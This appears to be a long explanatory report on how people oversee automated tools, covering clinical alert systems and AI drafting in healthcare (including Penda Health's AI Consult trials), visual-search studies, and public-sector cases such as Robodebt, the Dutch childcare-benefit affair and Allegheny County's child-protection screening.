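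Interrupting people with fewer alerts seems to help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those with a warning, and 1% of those with a reminder. The 97% may reflect how hard a mandatory alert is to get past more than how carefully doctors read it. But the hospital issued 52,146 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions, and it should probably review whether they are worth issuing.

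Alerts that depend on a fact about the patient may hold people's attention longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed a warning that appeared only if the patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases, or 63%, and the share stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance ranged from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology. It was 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because clinicians worried less about a drug the patient had already tolerated.

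Some alerts are also faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that asks doctors to verify a patient's home medicines but fires when a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it, a fault that more training for the doctor would not fix.

### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tried to avoid these problems in AI Consult, a system that covers nearly everything its staff do. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training followed by a supervised internship. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model at several points in a visit and returns one of three colours. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she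 must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when an officer asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had used that version. In 62% of the visits, the officers changed nothing in response to the advice. The physicians considered 115 of the outputs harmful, and 67 of those appeared, at least in part, in the officers' final notes. Follow-up found that no patient had been harmed by the harmful advice. Still, the officers were clearly not separating bad advice from good.

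### Tuning the thresholds and the timing

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the background version. The team first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. They settled on running it whenever the officer finished typing in an important field and moved to another.

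This caused a new problem when a red alert about an earlier step appeared while an officer was halfway through her notes. Acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the field, so the software checked her unfinished notes and raised another red alert about what was missing. Penda found this in testing and changed the rule. After the launch, staff who watched officers at work found that replies were arriving too late because so many requests were running at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

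Penda set the thresholds mainly by giving the model written examples of what should get each colour. It made missing vital signs a red alert, because an officer can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Missing details in the patient's history had set off so many red alerts that Penda relaxed that standard, although the details were reasonable to ask for. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives another example of alerts about missing information, in this case blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

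Even with better thresholds, officers at first acted on few alerts. Penda measured this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on any part of the notes was still red. The software ran silently for officers without access, so Penda could compare the two groups. Both groups' rates began at 35 to 40%. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training, and showed each officer how her rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others.

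The override rate is useful because it can reveal that staff never see an alert, don't read it, or disagree with it. Using it as a target is riskier, because an officer can lower her rate by following bad advice. An organisation that shows staff their override rates should also credit them for overrides that turn out to be right.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had given the tool to about half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random, so 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The results below cover the period from 1 March, when the coaching began.

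| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22–41) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1–19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 14 |

In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. As the study went on, the share of visits in which officers with the tool received a red alert on their first attempt fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from it.

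These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Such a high error rate helps explain how a system can raise a red alert in more than a third of visits without most of the alerts being false. If the harm occurred in only one case in a hundred, alerts that frequent would be mostly false.

The authors work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The physicians saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may be in record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for officers without it.

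Patients did not report a clear benefit. After eight days, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software logged several red alerts, but nobody saw them because the patient's officer was in the group without access to the tool. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant's officer had the tool, and it produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but alerts did not display reliably early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

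### No clear difference for patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later, larger cluster-randomised trial of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed, or dying. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

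Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower because the adjustment allows for differences between clinics and officers. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but 9% of those in the group without it, and such imbalances can reverse a small raw difference.

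Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, so a reader could easily miss that slightly more patients in the tool group had a failure. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Its estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

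The notes did improve, as in the 2025 study. In a sample of 2,000 visits, using the tool made the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the researchers found no difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or in how officers managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four US cents per patient. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

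Most people who visit a primary care clinic will recover whether or not their notes are good, so better notes may help too few of them for a difference to be detectable in two weeks. Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes but not in the care. The trial can't separate these explanations.

### A thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so. Another 40 were neutral, 31 were somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 were unsafe and inappropriate. The panel also judged whether each officer had been justified in following the advice or not. The counts in the paper's diagram of these decisions give this breakdown:

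| What the officer did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

The officers did not fully comply 805 times, and the panel thought they had good reason in only 104 of those cases. If the panel was right, the officers' responses could still have improved a lot, despite the earlier work on thresholds and coaching. An officer with a queue of patients might disagree with the panel, because it judged from the record and did not have to carry out the advice.

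The 92% of alerts that the panel rated safe and appropriate also can't be compared with the 15% in the worked example. Advice to record a missing temperature can be appropriate even if the patient was never in danger. Someone would have to follow up those patients to find out how many alerts pointed to a real harm.

Yellow alerts, which the panel did not review, can matter too. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow message suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Under Penda's original design, which had only red alerts, she would probably have sent him home. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time.

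### What a green tick leaves out

Korom and colleagues also counted the errors in visits where the software had ended on green. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits with a green tick for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those with a green tick for treatment. The figures for red were 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours were informative for both. But an officer who took the green tick to mean that nothing was wrong would have been mistaken about treatment one time in three. The colours did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, which the physicians found in 30.7% of the green cases and 29.4% of the red ones.

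Three of the safety reports involved harms that the software failed to prevent because it did not suggest a safer course. In one, a woman in her first trimester received a drug that is unsafe at that stage.

The more harms a tool misses, the more it matters what staff do when it raises no alarm. If the software in the worked example had a sensitivity of 60%, staff who acted on 95% of its true alarms would catch 57 flagged harms but only 12 of the 40 unflagged ones. The total of 69 is one fewer than they would catch with no tool.

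### Searching where nothing is marked

The example's drop from 70% to 30% on unflagged harms is somewhat harsher than the 32-point drop in the Nottingham mammography pilot.

Experiments on visual search suggest part of the reason. In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe asked 47 people without medical training to look for a target in noisy images while a camera tracked their eyes. For some of them, a simulated detection system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. In the first of two experiments, people with the marks found more targets overall but missed unmarked ones more often than people without marks. People with the marks also looked at less of each image. In the second experiment, the marks helped people identify an object rather than showing them where to look. These marks did not significantly raise the number of unmarked targets people missed,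 but they brought no benefit either.

People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

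Radiologists might reasonably filter out a gorilla because it is not a medical finding, so in 2021 Lauren Williams and colleagues tested them with a scan that contained a breast mass nine centimetres across. Of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules, 66% did not report the mass. Of another 30 who were asked to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. More experienced radiologists were no better at noticing it.

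These experiments involved no AI, but a lung tool may narrow a radiologist's search in the same way as an instruction to look for nodules. The radiologist would then be more likely to miss the 80-year-old woman's rib fractures, however well the tool detected pneumonia. The 2021 result suggests a simple remedy, which is to define the task as finding anything wrong with the patient and to have the report form ask about bones and soft tissue as well as lungs.

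### When harm is rare

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later found that when targets are rare, people give up sooner and also need more evidence before they report one.

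The effect also appears in real clinics. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. They knew the session was a test, which may account for some of the difference.

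An alarm makes this problem worse for the cases it doesn't flag. In the worked example, one case in 100 contains a harm before the software sorts them. Afterwards, the 9,415 unflagged cases contain 10 harms, or about one in 940. A person reading these has even less reason to expect a finding, and the better the software is, the rarer the remaining harms become. The same is true of the low-scoring mammograms in the MASAI trial, each read by only one radiologist.

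Telling staff to stay alert is unlikely to overcome this. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again. A hospital could try the same with old films, although that study did not test radiologists. It could also mix some flagged cases, with the flags hidden, into the unflagged pile so that readers occasionally find something. Both methods take staff time, and the hospital would have to measure missed harms in ordinary work to know whether they helped.

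Changing the display could also help. Penda added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether a yellow or red alert was coming. With a grey mark that read "check finished: no alert", officers would still know they could move on, and they would be less likely to assume the patient was fine. None of these studies compared the two marks, but a clinic could do so in a few weeks by giving each version to half of its staff and counting the errors in visits without an alert.

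## Deciding benefit, fraud and child-protection cases that a tool has scored

An official deciding on a benefit usually has only a file, whereas the radiologist with the 80-year-old woman's film can phone the ward and ask how she broke her ribs. The official has to work out from dates and amounts that someone is about to be harmed. If he approves a wrong debt, he won't see the person open the letter days later, and that person may have no way to reach him.

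Errors also repeat in this kind of work. A wrong rule in debt software affects every claimant who meets its conditions, whereas a fracture missed by a tired radiologist affects one patient. Many officials then have a chance to notice the error, and one who does could in principle protect the other claimants from it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a number of officials noticed, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

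### One student's debt

Robodebt, a programme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Part A*). The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this went wrong. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the commission's final report.

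By law, a person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a total for the year or for whatever period the employer had entered. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and treated any excess over the declared income as undeclared earnings.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December (13 fortnights), then leaves her job to study. From January to June she receives a student benefit and correctly declares no income. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 a fortnight. The tax office records $26,000 in earnings for the year.

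average income = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = $300 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 300 = $3,900

A 10% penalty brings this to $4,290, although she owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, was in much the same position. Austaxpolicy quotes her evidence that she worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and studied in the second.

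Somebody could have noticed the mistake at every stage of the student's case.

| Stage | What the office does | What somebody could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Compares $26,000 with a declared income of zero | Her benefit began only in January |
| First letter | Asks her to go online and confirm or explain the figure | She may have moved, or may confirm the figure because it is correct for the year |
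| Calculation | Spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights | Her file may show when the job ended |
| Debt notice | Demands repayment and adds a penalty | The notice does not explain how the software reached the amount |
| Collection | Takes money from her benefit or tax refund, or sends debt collectors | She calls to say that she was a student |

In an office that uses fraud scores, software would also rank her file after the match, according to how suspicious it looks. The official would then open it expecting to find a cheat.

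Her uneven income was typical. Austaxpolicy's article, written by an expert who reported to the commission, puts the share of earners with a stable income over the year at under 3% on youth payments, about 5% on unemployment or student benefits, and 5% to 10% on parenting payments. AUSPUBLAW's 2018 legal critique, *Robo-Debt Illegality*, argued that the averages were useless as evidence unless the person had held one job at a constant rate of pay.

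### Taking people out of the check

The department had matched its records with tax data for years, but only to choose which files to review. According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

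Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as before, with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the debt. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, yet it sent letters asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Moynihan adds in *Robodebt* that the letters did not tell people they could ask for more time.

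The problem had already appeared in pilots in 2015, when staff still handled these cases by hand. They relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied, and only about 40% of people made contact. The commission concluded, in a passage included in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that at that rate 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The full system did worse, and by 27 January 2017, 76% of the people it had processed (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging.

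The officials who remained often had no way to check the system's results. A whistleblower told a journalist that officers were not allowed to compare those results with evidence that a recipient or employer had already sent in. The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the commission that the debts came with no rationale and that staff were not trained to review averaged debts. The department also gave little weight to what recipients said. In InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, expresses disbelief that the department took a solicitor's second-hand affidavit more seriously than customers who said they had declared their income correctly.

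### Noticing without the power to act

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her objection that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". In January 2017 the head of the department assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that she was being misled. According to The Canberra Times, senior officials then met her and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

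Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, is suing the government over her treatment. She alleges that when she objected to averaging in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service. Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that the government denies receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

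Other officials had objected before the scheme began. Macdonald cites several in the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, who wrote in late 2014 and early 2015 that averaging conflicted with the law. According to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022), a tax office director asked the department in 2017 to "cease and desist" using the data until it gave an assurance about how it was using them, but the department insisted on continuing.

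None of these people trusted the software too much. Taylor looked at the cases, saw the error, understood what it would do to people and spoke up, the same four steps as in the X-ray example. She could not stop the letters, and the people who could did not act on what she told them. A confidence figure, a forced pause or a course on automation bias would have made no difference to her. But the hearings naturally drew staff who had noticed the error, so we can't tell from them how many others processed averaged debts without questioning them.

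### Why nothing changed

The managers running the scheme judged it by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia. They left the staff's concerns out of their 2016 briefings to the minister. The expected savings also depended on keeping officials out of the process, so anyone who asked for proper checks of files was in effect asking the department to give up part of its budget measure. SBS reports that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that senior leaders were intimidating and had created a culture where employees felt unable to raise risks.

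People higher up received false information as well. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it had investigated and no corrupt conduct by the other four. One of the two had intentionally misled officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman's report that year found that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited the report against critics for years.

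Successful appeals corrected individual debts but did not stop the department from using averaging to calculate others. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them, and the department corrected each of those cases. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have settled the question, but it did not. The first-level decisions were unpublished, so other claimants could not easily cite them. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case.

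In September 2019 the government's most senior legal adviser finally said that averaged tax data could not by themselves establish a debt. The department later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Some recipients probably did owe money, but nobody could identify them from the averages.

### What carries over to learned scores

Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. Its central step was a division that anyone could do by hand, so it provides no evidence about how far people defer to AI. But the office running it treated a statistical signal as proof and silence as agreement. It also increased the number of cases far beyond what staff could check, and gave the staff who saw the error no way to halt it. An office using a language model or a fraud score could do the same.

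A learned score may make the first steps harder too. Taylor could explain in one sentence what was wrong with averaging, because the rule was the same for everyone. An official who sees a risk score of 0.87 may not know which facts produced it, and if the score is wrong for one family, the official can't easily tell whether it is wrong for many others.

In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, the tax authority paid the benefit in advance and could demand it back later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the reviewing officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

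An official in that position has to find the reason himself, and he may take a missing signature or an unpaid bill as that reason. The consequences were severe because the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A family that could not document a small part of its childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

Checking one group more often can also make a model overstate that group's risk, which leads to still more checks. Suppose two groups of 10,000 families both make mistakes in 5% of applications. Officials check 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, choosing at random within each. They will find about 100 mistakes in the first group and 25 in the second. A model that learns from these findings, without allowing for how many families the officials checked, will rate the first group as four times as risky and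 send officials more of that group's files.

The model was only part of the affair. Much of the harm came from the harsh application of the law and from fraud investigations that treated all of a childcare agency's clients as suspects. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had wronged one such group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

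### Screeners who did not follow the score

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more freedom. When somebody reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to the family. Since 2016 a tool has shown the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for the risk that the child will later have to be removed from home.

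For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. The screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, which shows they were using it, but they followed it less when its score was wrong. They were especially good at picking out families whose scores were too low. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have scored higher.

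Before the tool, 63% of investigated referrals led to no new case and no link to an existing one. Afterwards the figure was 56%, so screeners were sending social workers to fewer families who turned out not to need the service. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the county may have contributed to the drop. It also leaves out children whose referrals the screeners turned away.

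*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes the screeners' success to their access to the correct records. They also had the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and the authority to disagree with the score, though they needed a supervisor's approval for some high scores. Robodebt's compliance officers lacked most of this. Comparing two offices in different countries can't prove that access and authority made the difference, but they seem the most likely explanation.

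Screeners who are free to disagree with a tool may also act on prejudice, so Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied how screeners' decisions affected racial disparities in the county over four years. If the score alone had decided, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, screeners described looking at the whole situation and correcting for what they saw as the tool's limits. Because the comparison is with the score alone, it doesn't show whether screeners treat families more equally with the tool than without it. The gap could also shrink while decisions about individual children got worse.

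Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared decisions before and after the tool came into use, and found that it narrowed some racial disparities. Two of the three helped to design the tool. A randomised field trial in Colorado by Grimon and Mills (2025 preprint) is stronger evidence that such scores can help. Fewer children were injured when screening teams had access to a risk score, although the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

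### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also use their discretion selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided which of several teachers should lose a contract. They first saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

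Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, the 904 participants from the general public were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher was from an ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so the problem was not specific to algorithms.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefit affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and if they're right, the effect could fade as officials forget the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the public, or know better what an experimenter hopes to see.

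For a 2025 report, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow one as the other, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

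Discrimination may be invisible in a single file. Suppose a tool compares equally qualified men and women and prefers the man in 60% of pairs. Each recommendation will look defensible by itself. A manager who sees ten pairs will find nothing odd about six men, because a fair tool would prefer six or more men in 38% of such sets. Someone who sees 100 pairs and counts 60 men has a much better reason to investigate, because a fair tool would prefer 60 or more men less than 3% of the time. Even a conscientious reviewer can't detect this bias one case at a time, so the office needs someone who looks at the decisions together.

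### Contact before an adverse decision

An office that sends letters about debts or fraud should speak to the person before it decides against them. The office then learns facts that aren't in its records, and the official hears from someone they would otherwise know only as a discrepancy. According to The Canberra Times, Kathleen Madgwick, whose 22-year-old son died by suicide after learning of a debt, told the Royal Commission that an automatic system will always miss vulnerability that doesn't appear on a person's file.

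The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people be able to respond online, in person or by phone, and have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before recovery begins. If a letter goes unanswered, the agency should try to reach the person another way, because the person may simply have moved.

Speaking to each person takes many staff when a scheme is large. By late 2016 Robodebt was sending 20,000 notices a week. A 15-minute call to each recipient would have taken 5,000 hours, or the full working week of about 140 people. An office without those people should send fewer letters. The department tried to avoid needing the extra staff, but it still had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

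### Access to the source data

The official needs to see the facts behind the match or score, including anything the person has already sent in. In the student's case, it would be enough for the screen to show that the job ended in December and the benefit started in January. Putting those dates above the discrepancy might also stop the official from assuming that the student hid income. The official also needs permission and time to use these facts, which the whistleblower said Robodebt's officers lacked.

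A manager can test whether officials are able to notice errors by giving them some old files with known errors and asking them to find the errors using only the screens they have at work. If nobody can, the officials' approval of a case is very weak evidence that it was decided correctly.

### Power to stop a batch

An official who finds an error in the rule itself, rather than in a single case, should be able to hold every letter that depends on that rule. If the pilot's rate had applied to Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week, each week of delay would have produced another 12,000 probably inaccurate debts, too many for officials to correct one by one.

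Managers may worry that one mistaken employee could block thousands of lawful decisions. Keeping holds short would limit that risk. For instance, any official could stop a batch for two working days, after which a named senior person would have to release it and give the reason in writing. That person could not easily claim later that nobody had raised the problem.

The office could add a routine check that doesn't depend on anyone's courage. For example, it could draw 50 random letters from each batch, establish the facts by contacting the people concerned, and hold the batch if five or more letters are wrong. This would stop a batch with 20% wrong letters about 98% of the time, and one with 2% wrong letters less than 1% of the time. At an hour a file, the check would take 50 hours of staff time, which would cost a small fraction of what the office spends on posting 20,000 letters and dealing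 with the replies. The threshold should be lower if a single mistake could make a family lose its home or a child.

### Appeals that reach the caseworker

Officials often never hear that a tribunal has overturned their decision, so they keep making the same mistake. The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. It also called for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and for managers to review and respond to it. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

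Sending rulings to senior officials would have helped with Robodebt only if those officials had wanted to know. The agency should therefore also send the result to the caseworker and his team, along with the fact that changed the outcome. In the student's case, one sentence would be enough: "The debt was set aside because she was not receiving the benefit while she had the job."

An office can make many errors and receive few appeals, because appealing takes confidence, time and some understanding of the decision. If 10,000 people are given wrong debts and one in 50 appeals, the office receives 200 appeals. If it loses them all but corrects only those files, the other 9,800 people are left paying money they do not owe. After a successful appeal, somebody should find and correct every other case with the same fault without waiting for a complaint.

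## Checking notes, code and designs that a tool has drafted

An official who sees a fraud score still has to write the decision himself, but if software also drafts it, he only has to read and sign it. Many doctors now work this way with letters and visit notes, and many programmers with code. Some engineers have begun to do the same with safety analyses.

### Why reading a draft is not like writing one

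Suppose the 80-year-old woman recovers from her pneumonia and software drafts the hospital's letter to her family doctor. The letter gives the diagnosis, the antibiotic and the date of her next X-ray, but leaves out the rib fractures. Every sentence is correct, so a hospital doctor who checks the letter line by line will find nothing to change.

If she wrote the letter herself, she would have to go through the record and might come across the fractures. A draft removes that reason to read the record. It also contains many claims, whereas a recommendation is usually a single claim that she can compare with her own view. If a letter contains 40 statements and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, about one letter in three will contain a mistake.

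*For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, distinguishes transcribing what people said from judging what belongs in the record. The Hospitalist quotes Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, as warning that AI tends to fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language" that can mask omissions. He adds that an AI scribe can document only what somebody says aloud. If a doctor sees bruises on a woman's arms but doesn't mention them while her son is in the room, the drafted note will leave them out.

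### Patient messages with planted errors

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

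Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians in 20 must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A clinic that counts edits as proof of checking would record those drafts as checked even though the errors remained.

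The simulation had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the child's diabetes without a draft. But most of the drafts were sound, which the researchers suggest may have made the physicians complacent.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies or better, and the drafts drew praise for their empathy in several studies. In live pilots, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and the time savings were inconsistent.

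A later study compared AI drafts with doctors' actual replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the work of editing.

### Visit notes

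An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

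| Problem in the draft | Share of notes | Share of notes where it was serious (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented content | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real content that was wrong or misattributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
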